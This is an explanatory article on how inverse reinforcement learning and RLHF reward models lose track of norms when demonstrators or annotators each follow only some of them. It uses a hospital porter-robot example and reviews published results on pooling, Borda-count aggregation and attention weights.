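# Learning separate norms from demonstrators who each follow only some of them

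## What is a partial demonstration of a norm set?

In learning from demonstration, a machine learning system works out how to behave by watching people do a task. For example, a hospital might want a robot to take over some of the work of staff who carry trays through the corridors at night. The robot learns from recordings of two of them, Ruth and Omar. Ruth always keeps quiet near the wards and Omar always gives way to patients, but neither does both, and neither says anything about it. The hospital wants the robot to do both.

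The norm set is the full list of norms that a learner should end up respecting, here keeping quiet and giving way. Each recording is a partial demonstration, meaning behaviour that follows some norms in the set and ignores others without any signal that it does so. Giving way is an omitted norm in Ruth's recordings because it is in the set but they do not reflect it. Her adherence profile, the list of which norms she follows and which she ignores, shows that she keeps quiet but does not give way. The robot receives only the recorded trips, not the norm set or the profiles.

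*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a 2019 conference paper, defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that one another follow it. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it, so it is only a common preference. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm. The difference matters for a learner that watches people through a camera, because video shows whether they comply but mostly doesn't show what they demand of each other. A norm that the whole community insists on can therefore look weak on video if few people follow it.

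The robot also can't look the norms up. Drivers have lane markings and right-of-way laws, but a robot in a corridor has only conventions about how close to pass, which side to keep to and how to yield in a tight space. These conventions vary between cultures and are rarely written down, according to *ACME* (2026), a dataset on how robots move among people.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Engineers have long built such conventions into robots as weighted terms in a navigation cost. According to *SoGuDiff* (2026), they set the weights by hand or recover them from human demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the demonstrator is at least roughly pursuing that reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with imitation learning, which copies the link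 from situation to action without assuming that the actions are good. IRL infers the preferences behind the actions, and those can still guide a robot in a corridor that appears in none of the demonstrations.

A demonstration here is a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions on one trip. A feature fᵢ is a measurable aspect of a trajectory, such as the distance kept from a patient or whether the person complied with a norm. A reward weight θᵢ is a number that sets how much feature fᵢ counts. The reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its features, θ · f(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + ….

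Behaviour alone does not determine the weights. If they are all zero, every trajectory is equally good, so whatever the person did was optimal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour. People also sometimes fail to do what is best by their own standards. Researchers usually address this second problem, and partly address the first, by treating people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose options with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. Better options are then more likely but not certain. Rawat and Rust show that economists who study choices over time arrived at the same formula independently.

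The standard form of IRL built on this model is maximum entropy IRL. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a requirement: on average, the model's trajectories must show the same feature totals as the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over trajectories meet it. They took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that favours no path more than the requirement forces it to. That distribution has the form

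P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ)

The numerator grows with the reward, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators over every trajectory the person could have taken, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. (Where chance partly decides what an action leads to, the formula gains a factor for the probability of those outcomes.)

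To fit the weights, the learner looks for the θ that maximizes the product of these probabilities over all the demonstrations. For each feature, it compares the average in the demonstrations with the average predicted by the current weights. If people keep quiet more often than predicted, the learner raises the weight on quiet; if they do so less often, it lowers the weight. It stops when the two averages match. A later version handles chance events more carefully, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

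Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and fitted a single set of weights to all the drivers. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a route-preference model for Google Maps, based on 110 million trips. Fitting one reward function to everyone's demonstrations, as if one person had produced them all, is called pooling. It is convenient, but when demonstrations are partial, it makes norms look less important than they are.

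### A hospital in four numbers

In a small example, there are K norms, and each applies to its own yes-or-no decision on a trip, such as whether to keep quiet at the ward door or whether to give way to the patient. Complying with a norm is worth 4 to someone who follows it and 0 to someone who ignores it, minus 1 in either case for the time or effort. Each demonstrator follows exactly one norm.

For Ruth, keeping quiet is worth 4 − 1 = 3 and not bothering is worth 0, so under the Boltzmann-rational model she keeps quiet with probability e³/(e³ + 1) = 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. Giving way is worth 0 − 1 = −1, so she does it with probability 1/(1 + e¹), or about 0.27. These probabilities replace the "always" and "never" of the opening case and are closer to how people behave. With two norms, each party complies on the following shares of trips.

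| | Keeps quiet | Gives way | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 95% | 27% | 26% |
| Omar | 27% | 95% | 26% |
| A robot that values both norms at 4 | 95% | 95% | 91% |

Because the decisions are separate, the likelihood of a trip splits into one factor per norm, and a learner that is given the cost can calculate a norm's value from its compliance rate p as 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)). A rate of 95% gives 4 and a rate of 27% gives 0. So from enough of Ruth's trips, maximum entropy IRL recovers the values her behaviour expresses, 4 for quiet and 0 for giving way. The inference is statistically sound and the zero fairly describes Ruth's behaviour, but the robot should not use it as the value of giving way.

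Ruth is easy to confuse with someone who is merely erratic. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) describes three shoppers who enter a mall by the same door. Two want the same electronics shop, but one walks straight there while the other wanders into side corridors and doubles back. The third wants a clothes shop. The wanderer has the same preference as the direct walker but is less consistent, while the third shopper has a different preference. The paper models consistency with a temperature, which divides all the rewards before the exponential, so a higher temperature makes choices more random. The hospital example has a temperature of 1. If it were 3, Ruth would keep quiet 73% of the time and give way 42% of the time. An erratic demonstrator's choices move closer to a coin flip on every norm, whereas someone who ignores one norm complies less with that norm only.

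### Why a norm goes missing

Ruth rarely gives way. At least six things could lie behind that, and they should lead the robot to different conclusions.

Ruth may be indifferent to the norm, in which case zero is the right estimate of how much she values it, and a robot that served only her could drop it. But other people in the hospital demand the norm, and the estimate doesn't show how much it matters to them.

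A demonstrator may care about patients' right of way but have been paying attention to the ward doors. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances, although the distance matters. The robot later keeps the cup upright but passes too close to the laptop. When inattention is the cause, the demonstrations carry no information about the norm's value (Merker and colleagues represent this as an attention weight of zero on that feature), and the learner should keep whatever belief it already had reason to hold.

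A demonstrator may also omit a norm because following all of them at once is too hard. Merker and colleagues give this as part of their explanation of the laptop example, where it is difficult to control the cup's angle, the obstacles and the distances together. Suppose giving way is worth 4 to Ruth, but the effort of doing so with a full tray subtracts 5. The net reward is −1, so she gives way 27% of the time, as if she did not care. The learner should keep the norm at full value and attribute the omission to the effort, which comes from the limits of human arms and attention and may not apply to a robot with a steadier grip.

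If no patients were about on Ruth's nights, she never had to decide whether to give way. The likelihood then has no factor for that decision, so the recordings are not evidence for or against the norm. Learners make the mistake of treating the missing decision as evidence for or against a norm. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated two sorts of traveller crossing a grid, one fond of grass and one fond of rocks, with water that neither could enter. Their method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that no traveller had happened to visit. A robot could likewise treat a corridor as off-limits because nobody used it last night. Such mistakes are especially likely with prohibitions, norms that rule options out, because people who keep a prohibition typically do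 nothing that an observer could see, as *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* notes.

A person's role can exempt them from a norm. A resuscitation team on its way to an emergency doesn't keep quiet or give way, and nobody minds. The same paper gives the example of a classroom, where a learner using IRL would think the teacher was violating the norms that the students keep. The learner should instead conclude that the norm depends on a person's role. It must then work out whether the norm applies to itself. For a robot carrying trays, the norm probably applies as it would to an ordinary porter.

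Finally, Ruth may disagree with the norm because she thinks that stopping a rattling trolley for every patient wakes the rest of the ward, and that nobody should do it. If she considers the norm harmful, its value to her is negative and her compliance falls below 27%. If she considers it merely pointless, she looks like someone who is indifferent to it. Either way, she and Omar disagree about what belongs in the norm set, and the robot would be taking Omar's side if it added the "missing" norm.

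An experiment in *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) shows how hard it is to tell disagreement from division of labour. One simulated expert helps people, another cleans dirty tiles, and both avoid stepping on vases. Peschl and colleagues treat the two as being in normative conflict, and their method finds a balance by asking which of two trajectories is better. In the experiment, a program answered these questions according to a preset ratio of priorities. But helping people and cleaning compete only because an episode lasts 50 steps. The same demonstrations could equally be read as partial demonstrations of one norm set.

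### What the learner has and what it is for

Some of these puzzles are easier when the data are labelled, meaning that each demonstration comes with the identity of the person who gave it. If Ruth keeps quiet on about nineteen of twenty labelled trips and gives way on about five, her adherence profile is fairly clear, though the labels don't show why she usually doesn't give way. Without labels, a trip on which somebody both kept quiet and gave way fits Ruth and Omar equally well, and about a quarter of all trips are like that.

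Peschl and colleagues had demonstrations labelled with the expert who gave them, so they learned one reward function per expert and combined these afterwards. They named unlabelled demonstrations as future work, since learning a separate reward for each person may not be feasible with large real-world collections. Shah and colleagues studied the unlabelled case by shuffling ten trajectories from each of two types of traveller into one set. Like Zhu and colleagues, they used a mixture model, in which each demonstration comes from one of several hidden types, each with its own reward function.

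The learner's aim determines what counts as success. If the aim is to reproduce each person's behaviour, for example to predict Ruth's next trip, her omissions are part of the right answer, and the reason for them hardly matters as long as it persists. If the aim is to recover each norm, the learner should find a norm of quiet and a norm of giving way, each worth 4 to anyone who follows it. The hospital wants the robot to act on the whole norm set, so the robot needs both the separate norms and a judgement about which omissions to fill in. It should give way where Ruth merely forgot to, but it should not hold a resuscitation team to a porter's norms.

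These aims call for different behavior even when the learning goes perfectly. Ziebart and colleagues' method guarantees that once the learner's feature averages match the demonstrator's, the learner does as well as the demonstrator by whatever weights the demonstrator was actually pursuing. A robot that matched Ruth in this way would satisfy her but would keep both of the hospital's norms on only 26% of its trips.

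## Why does pooling demonstrations make norms look unimportant?

Suppose the hospital combines Ruth's and Omar's recordings and fits a single reward function to them. Ruth kept quiet on 95% of her trips and Omar on 27% of his, so if they made equally many trips, the combined recordings show quiet on 61% of trips. The fitted reward function therefore describes one porter who cares moderately about quiet, although neither Ruth nor Omar behaves that way.

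### How the norms shrink

With K norms and K demonstrators who each follow a different one, pooled compliance with any norm is the average of one follower and K − 1 non-followers:

p̄ = (0.953 + (K − 1) × 0.269) / K

The fitted value of the norm is the cost of 1 plus the log-odds of that average, or 1 + ln(p̄/(1 − p̄)). The norm's true value to anyone who follows it is 4.

| Norms in the set (K) | Pooled compliance | Log-odds | Fitted value |
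|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 49.7% | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 40.6% | −0.38 | 0.62 |

A robot that maximizes the fitted reward follows a norm only if the norm's fitted value exceeds the cost of 1. With two norms, the fitted value is a little above the cost, so the robot follows both. But if giving way cost 2 in a narrow corridor, the robot would stop doing it there, although the norm is still worth 4 to Omar. With three or more norms, the fitted value is below the cost, by a tiny margin for three and a larger one for five. The robot then breaks every norm, even though each had a demonstrator who followed it on 95% of trips.

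In the three-norm case, the fitted reward also ranks a robot that keeps none of the norms above one that keeps all three. Judging by the values their behaviour expresses, all three demonstrators would prefer the opposite. Keeping all three norms gives each of them 4 for the norm they care about minus 3 in costs, a net of 1, and keeping none gives them 0.

More recordings would not help, because the calculation already assumes enough data to know every rate exactly. Stronger conviction among followers would barely raise the fitted values, since nobody can comply on more than 100% of trips. Even if every follower always kept their norm, the fitted value would rise only to 1.05 with three norms and 0.66 with five. A learner that fitted each person separately and then averaged the rewards would get higher values than pooling gives (2, 1.33 and 0.8).

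### Why matching averages has this effect

Maximum entropy IRL matches feature averages, which don't show how compliance is spread across people. Three porters who each keep every norm on half their trips would produce almost the same averages as three who each firmly uphold one norm, so the method would learn almost the same weights from both groups.

The pooled model makes a prediction that the recordings could show to be wrong. With two norms, it predicts that a trip will keep both with probability 0.61 × 0.61, or 37%, while the true figure is 26%. Mixture models use such correlations between norms, but a single reward that adds up one term per norm has no weight that could represent them.

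Matching averages also makes pooling appealing. As Gleave and Toyer explain, a learner that matches the demonstrator's averages is guaranteed to do as well as the demonstrator when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The guarantee doesn't require the recordings to come from one person, so a learner trained on pooled recordings does as well as the average demonstrator, whether judged by the hospital's values or anyone else's.

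In the three-norm hospital, that is a poor standard. Keeping a norm is worth 4 − 1 = 3 to the hospital, so a perfect trip is worth 9. The average demonstrator earns about 4.5, and so does a robot that chooses with the fitted model's probabilities. A robot that instead always takes the option with the highest fitted reward keeps no norms and earns 0. The guarantee does not cover this robot because it does not match the averages.

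### The case for pooling: like-minded teachers

Pooling is easier to defend when the demonstrators are nearly alike. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) studied teachers who share an underlying reward with weights w*, but each teacher i acts on w* + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is random noise. As motivation, they cite the philosopher John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar because people have common rules in mind but follow them only approximately, owing to limited memory, distraction and shifts of attention.

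Noothigattu and colleagues use as their benchmark a policy that picks one teacher at random for each trip and copies that teacher throughout. They prove that any learner that closely matches the pooled feature averages, as maximum entropy IRL does, earns almost exactly what this benchmark earns, measured by w*, if there are enough teachers and the recordings are long enough. The number of teachers the proof requires grows in proportion to the number of features and to the inverse square of the permitted error. This number can be large, but they mention a system for ethical dilemmas that used data from 1.3 million people.

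They then show that the benchmark is itself close to the best policy for w*. If the noise in each weight is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and there are d features, the expected shortfall is at most on the order of dσ. They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can beat the benchmark, even with unlimited data, because two different shared rewards can produce the same spread of behaviour. But in problems with a single repeated decision, they can recover the best policy whenever the data determine it.

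In a small example of the favourable case, three porters value both norms, but at 3.5, 4 and 4.5, and pooling their trips gives a fitted value of 3.93. For demonstrators like these, pooling is simple, uses all the data and needs no record of who gave which demonstration.

The result assumes that the reward is linear in bounded features and that every teacher acts optimally for their own weights. It also assumes that the noise comes from the same distribution for each teacher, is independent across features, and rarely takes extreme values. Partial adherence is compatible with a linear reward. In the hospital, for example, w* gives every norm a weight of 4, and Ruth's noise is 0 for quiet and −4 for giving way.

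The features are not independent, because a demonstrator who follows exactly one norm must ignore the others. This dependence explains little of why the norms look unimportant. If each demonstrator instead followed each norm independently with probability 1/K, every pooled compliance rate would be the same and the norms would look just as unimportant.

The noise does damage because it is large. The guarantee is useful only when deviations are small, but here the typical deviation (the root mean square) is 2.8 with two norms and 3.6 with five, against a true weight of 4. The guarantee therefore permits a shortfall about as large as the whole reward at stake. It wouldn't help if other people overvalued a norm by as much as Ruth undervalues it. Pooling one demonstrator who values giving way at 0 with another who values it at 8 gives a fitted value of 1.55, even though their average is 4, the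 true weight.

The hospital's staff sometimes act suboptimally even by their own standards, which makes the problem milder in this case. If each of five demonstrators always followed their own norm and never followed another, pooled compliance would be 20% and the fitted value would be −0.39, as if people disliked complying even apart from the effort.

Rawls's distracted moral agent is a fair model for a porter who occasionally forgets one norm or another, but a bad one for Ruth, who omits the same norm every night. Only the theorem's comparison with the benchmark still applies to her, because it holds for any set of teachers, like-minded or not. It guarantees a robot about as good as a porter drawn at random.

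### Pooled feedback for language models

Chatbot developers face the same problem with a different kind of data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators mark the better of two responses to a prompt. A reward model learns from these marks to score responses, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The standard reward model, the Bradley–Terry model, treats annotators as Boltzmann-rational choosers between two options, with the score u as the reward. Developers usually fit one u to all the annotators' marks.

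Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that one u represents when the annotators differ. They use the term hidden context for anything that influences a mark but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they had. Their main theorem shows that ranking options by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

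Fitting again matches averages. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each option, averaged over its opponents, equals the observed average. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking options by score gives the same order as ranking them by observed average win rate. The theorem also holds with the usual small penalty on large scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

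An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs has three options, and annotators who always mark the one that is worth more to them.

| Option | Worth to annotators | Average worth | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2 | 25% |

A beats both B and C, with 60% of the marks in each comparison. B loses to A but beats C with 90%, which raises its average above A's. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most annotators prefer A and A is worth more than twice as much as B on average. Without C in the comparisons, A would come first, so the order of two options depends on which others are in the data.

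Borda count ignores how strongly people feel, for much the same reason that a more devoted Ruth hardly changes the pooled weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it amounts to replacing the value each annotator gives an option with its rank in that annotator's list, then averaging the ranks. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them mark down information about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The omission benefits the majority slightly but hurts poorer students a great deal. Counting intensity would fix this case, but as the paper notes, it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

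Comparisons don't show how strongly annotators prefer one option to another. Suppose half the annotators in one population gain 3 from an option and half lose 1, while in a second population half gain 1 and half lose 3. In both populations, the option wins half its comparisons with an alternative worth 0. The comparison results are the same, even though the option is good on average for the first population and bad for the second.

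Siththaranjan and colleagues also have a favourable result, similar to the one for like-minded teachers. If the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every option, the fitted scores rank the options by average worth. Ordinary inconsistency may come close to meeting that condition. But a rule that only some annotators apply affects only the options that break it, so the result doesn't cover it.

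Borda count can also favor keeping every norm. Suppose the hospital shows its staff pairs of complete trips and asks which is better. There are three norms, and each staff member values one but counts the burden of following all three. Across all eight possible combinations, a trip that keeps every norm wins 57% of its comparisons, a trip that keeps none wins 43%, and the others fall in between. The trip that keeps every norm ranks first because everyone finds it acceptable, while a trip that keeps only Ruth's norm pleases Ruth and annoys the others. With five norms the order reverses, to 42% for keeping all and 58% for keeping none, because the total burden then outweighs the one norm each person values. Comparing whole trips therefore preserves the norms for slightly more norms than watching single decisions does, but it also fails when there are too many.

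### Helpful labels, harmless labels

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these ideas on data that resemble the hospital's recordings. Anthropic had published a collection of conversations, each with two candidate responses. In one part, raters had marked the more helpful and honest response, and in the other, the more harmless one. Each choice was therefore based on only one of the two norms, and the pooled data did not include a label for which one.

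In the original data, however, a reward model could infer from the prompt which norm the rater had applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite norm. This deliberately made the effect of a hidden norm sharper than it would be in the original data. When GPT-3.5 labelled by the same norm as the original raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time, similar to the agreement between researchers and raters in the original project.

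They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B as a reward model on the helpfulness marks, on the harmlessness marks and on both together. They then scored 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher. To check ordinary usefulness, they also measured how often each model agreed with human raters about which response was more helpful.

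| Reward model | Training marks | Jailbreak rate | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional, ten categories | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

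Pooling the two sorts of marks kept most of the helpfulness but lost much of the harmlessness. The model trained only on the harmlessness marks almost never preferred the harmful response, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance, so dropping the helpfulness marks did not solve the problem.

Distributional preference learning, the method in the lower rows, gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. One version fits a mean and a variance, and the other fits probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. In training, the model estimates the chance that a score drawn for one response exceeds a score drawn for the other, and adjusts the distributions to make the observed marks likely. A wide distribution suggests that people, or their instructions, disagree about a response. More data would not narrow it, because the disagreement would remain.

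The method did detect the mixing. From the fitted distributions, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. In the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness marks alone and 0.77 for harmlessness marks alone, but 0.53 for the combined data. The other version showed the same pattern. A low share could warn a developer who doesn't know that the data mix several norms.

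Detection alone did not make the models safer. On average scores, both distributional models scored the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from cautious scoring, which ranks responses by the bottom 1% of their range of scores, so that a response that is excellent by one norm and terrible by another scores badly. The resulting 13.4% is still well above the 3.7% of the model trained on harmlessness alone. These figures describe reward models comparing pairs of responses, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with them.

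Cautious scoring would not reliably make the robot follow the hospital's norms either. Suppose the robot must choose whether to give way. The learner could treat the disagreement as being about breaking the norm, which is worth −4 to those who care and 0 to everyone else, while complying is worth −1 to everyone. A cautious robot then gives way. But the learner could also treat the disagreement as being about complying, which is worth 3 to some and −1 to the rest, while not complying is worth 0 to everyone. A cautious robot then doesn't give way. Comparisons between these two options fit both descriptions equally well. Comparisons with other options may distinguish the descriptions, and perhaps they did in the jailbreak experiment, where the harmful responses received the wider ranges in the case the paper illustrates.

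### What later work adds and disputes

Researchers in social choice, the study of how groups combine preferences, have since disagreed about how bad the Borda result is. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two prefer red to green to blue, and three prefer blue to red to green. Borda count picks red, which the paper considers counterintuitive because a majority put blue first. But everyone ranks red first or second, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues similarly describe Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority, with the risk that bland responses do well.

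The result is also less general than its usual summary, that RLHF implements Borda count. Real reward models cannot score each response independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda count cannot be realized with a linear reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem from the same paper showing that a fitted model with a linear reward can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The three-norm hospital shows a similar failure with demonstrations instead of comparisons, since the pooled reward gives a higher score to a robot that all three demonstrators like less. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss restores agreement with both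 unanimous and majority preferences.

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, dispute the label for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They show that DPO ranks responses as Borda count does if every annotator ranks all the responses and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give any of them. But under DPO, adding an annotator who ranks a response first can make that response less likely, which never happens in standard probabilistic Borda voting.

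Real instances appear in an OpenAI dataset of 1,399 sets of rankings, each covering four responses and about 17 people. In one, adding one more supporter of a response cut its probability from 0.87 to 0.27. At DPO's usual setting, reversals like this, or the opposite case in which adding someone who ranks a response last raises its probability, appeared in about 14–20% of the sets where one person's ranking made a noticeable difference. They were negligible when the chatbot started with no preference among the responses. Collecting more feedback from people who uphold a norm may therefore not strengthen it.

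If the loss function determines the voting rule, a developer could change the rule by choosing another loss. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design losses that correspond to different rules, which makes the choice explicit. Many developers already change the rule without intending to. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers commonly reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before fitting, which replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, a ranking by the number of majority contests won. In the hospital, using only majority verdicts would be worse than ordinary pooling if the staff judged one norm at a time. With three or more norms, most people would vote to skip each one, and the data would no longer show that a minority cares about it.

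Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat in a majority of comparisons, so it doesn't need a single score. Halpern and colleagues report that this achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee on average welfare when each annotator supplies one comparison. But it still doesn't recover the hospital's norm set. When staff compare whole trips with three norms, the majority preferences form a cycle. A majority prefers no norms to one, one norm to any pair that includes it, two norms to all three, and all three to none. One solution keeps one norm on three trips in seven, two norms on another three, and all three norms on only one.

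These rules differ in how they settle conflicts between people who have all expressed a view. When demonstrations are partial, some of the apparent views may not exist. A porter who never thought about patients' right of way has not rejected it, but every pooled method above counts each trip on which the porter failed to give way as a vote against it. If the hospital had a record of which norms each person was attending to, it could fit each norm only to the trips of people attending to it, and it would recover the value of 4 however many norms there were.

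## Can a learner tell an unimportant norm from one that was ignored?

A hospital is unlikely to have a record of which norms each porter was attending to, so the learner would have to infer this from the trips. For example, it would have to work out whether Ruth gives way on only 27% of trips because the norm doesn't matter to her or because she never thought about it.

### Importance and attention

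Merker and colleagues give every feature an attention weight βᵢ as well as a reward weight θᵢ. The attention weight is how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour expresses the value they place on the feature. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁f₁(τ) + β₂θ₂f₂(τ) + …)

Unlike a single temperature, separate attention weights allow a person to be careful about one feature and careless about another.

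Each attention weight only ever appears multiplied by its reward weight, so behaviour depends on the two only through their product. In the hospital, complying lowers reward by 1, so the log-odds of complying with a norm are βθ − 1 (assuming people always attend to this loss). If a porter gives way on 73% of trips, βθ is 2. The norm could be worth 2 to them with full attention, 4 with half attention or 20 with a tenth. If attention cannot exceed 1, the norm is worth at least 2, but the data give no upper limit.

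Ruth's product is 0, which is even less informative because either factor could be 0. If the attention weight is 0, every possible value of the norm predicts the same trips.

Suppose that before seeing any trips, the learner gives a 50% chance that giving way is worth 4 to Ruth and she attends to it, 30% that it is worth nothing to her, and 20% that it is worth 4 but she ignores it. Its beliefs then change as follows.

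| Trips seen | Worth 4, and she attends | Worth 0 | Worth 4, but she ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1, not giving way | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| 20, giving way on 5 | almost 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 2,000, giving way on 538 | almost 0 | 60% | 40% |

The learner soon rules out the explanation that Ruth values the norm and is attending to it. But the other two explanations both predict that she gives way on 27% of trips, so each new trip multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The odds between them stay at the initial 3 to 2, however many trips the learner sees.

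The robot's choice depends on those odds. At 3 to 2, giving way gains 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on average and loses 1, so the robot gives way. If the learner had started with odds of 9 to 1 that the norm was worthless, the average gain would be 0.4 and the robot would not give way. The robot gives way only if the chance that Ruth ignored a norm she values is above 25%.

Standard IRL also has a prior on this question, though an unstated one. It assumes that demonstrators attend fully to every feature, so it gives the "ignored" explanation a probability of zero.

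Omar's trips would help if the learner assumed that he and Ruth place the same value on each norm. His compliance of 95% gives a product of 4, so both of them would have to value the norm, and Ruth's zero would have to come from her attention. But the assumption itself rules out the possibility that Ruth is indifferent to the norm. Merker and colleagues make it only for a single person, when they combine someone's first demonstrations with later ones the robot requested. They fit one set of reward weights to both batches, with different attention weights for each. Assuming the same values seems reasonable for one person on one afternoon, but less so for two porters who may disagree.

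### The same problem in surveys

Economists who study how people choose between jobs, journeys or products use the term "attribute non-attendance" for ignoring an attribute of the options. Their usual statistical model sorts respondents into classes, fixing an attribute's weight at zero in some classes and estimating it in others. Researchers then treat the share of people in the zero classes as the share who ignored the attribute. *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* calls this approach misguided because the results are likely to confuse ignoring an attribute with ordinary differences in taste. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* similarly warns that the usual models often cannot separate people who ignore an attribute from people who value it little, so they overestimate how many ignore it.

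More flexible models give lower estimates of inattention, but those estimates still depend on the analyst's assumptions. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) used up to 2,048 classes and found only one attribute that people seemed to ignore, waiting time, with about 23% of the sample insensitive to it. The model didn't allow anyone to prefer a longer wait. As the paper acknowledges, this restriction may have produced the estimates of zero sensitivity, which count as proof of inattention only for an analyst who finds a preference for longer waits implausible.

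Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013), in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, asked respondents why they had ignored attributes. From the answers, they concluded that the standard practice of giving every ignored attribute a weight of zero was inappropriate.

The ambiguity can be avoided with other kinds of data. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves that, under its model of choice, attention and preferences can be determined separately if the researcher can see what people choose when shown only one attribute at a time. Online shops often have such data, according to the paper, because shoppers filter products by a single attribute. Ruth, however, faces the ward doors, the patients and the tray all at once on her trips.

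Inattention also doesn't always work like a multiplier. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver who paid limited attention to objects on the road, then fitted an ordinary reward model to 100 of the driver's trajectories. In the scenario the researchers selected, the model could not capture the driving, even though the fit could also adjust how random and how short-sighted the driver was. Someone who doesn't notice an obstacle may plan a different route from someone who notices it and doesn't care. In the hospital, a porter who failed to see a patient might brake at the last moment, whereas an indifferent one would steer smoothly past. Detailed recordings could therefore contain clues that a yes-or-no record of compliance leaves out.

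### Looking for features that vary

Merker and colleagues' method looks for features that the demonstrator didn't consistently attend to, for whatever reason, so that the robot can ask for demonstrations that focus on them. It doesn't try to settle the question from demonstrations alone. It assumes that someone who cares about the distance to a laptop will keep it within a narrow range, and that the distance will vary more if they aren't thinking about it. The method has four steps.

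1. The robot calculates the variance of each feature across the initial demonstrations.
2. It compares each variance with two reference distributions, one for demonstrators who attend to the feature and one for those who don't. To build these, the researchers simulated a demonstrator for every possible subset of the features, with an attention weight of 80 on the features in the subset and 0 on the rest. Each simulated demonstrator gave 20 demonstrations. The researchers drew ten of these at random, calculated the variance, repeated this 500 times, and fitted a chi-squared distribution to the results.
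3. For every subset of features, the robot calculates how likely the observed variances would be if the demonstrator had neglected exactly that subset. It treats the features as independent, so it multiplies one probability per feature.
4. It multiplies the result by a prior probability for the subset and picks the subset with the highest total. The prior comes from a language model's judgement of which features are relevant to the task.

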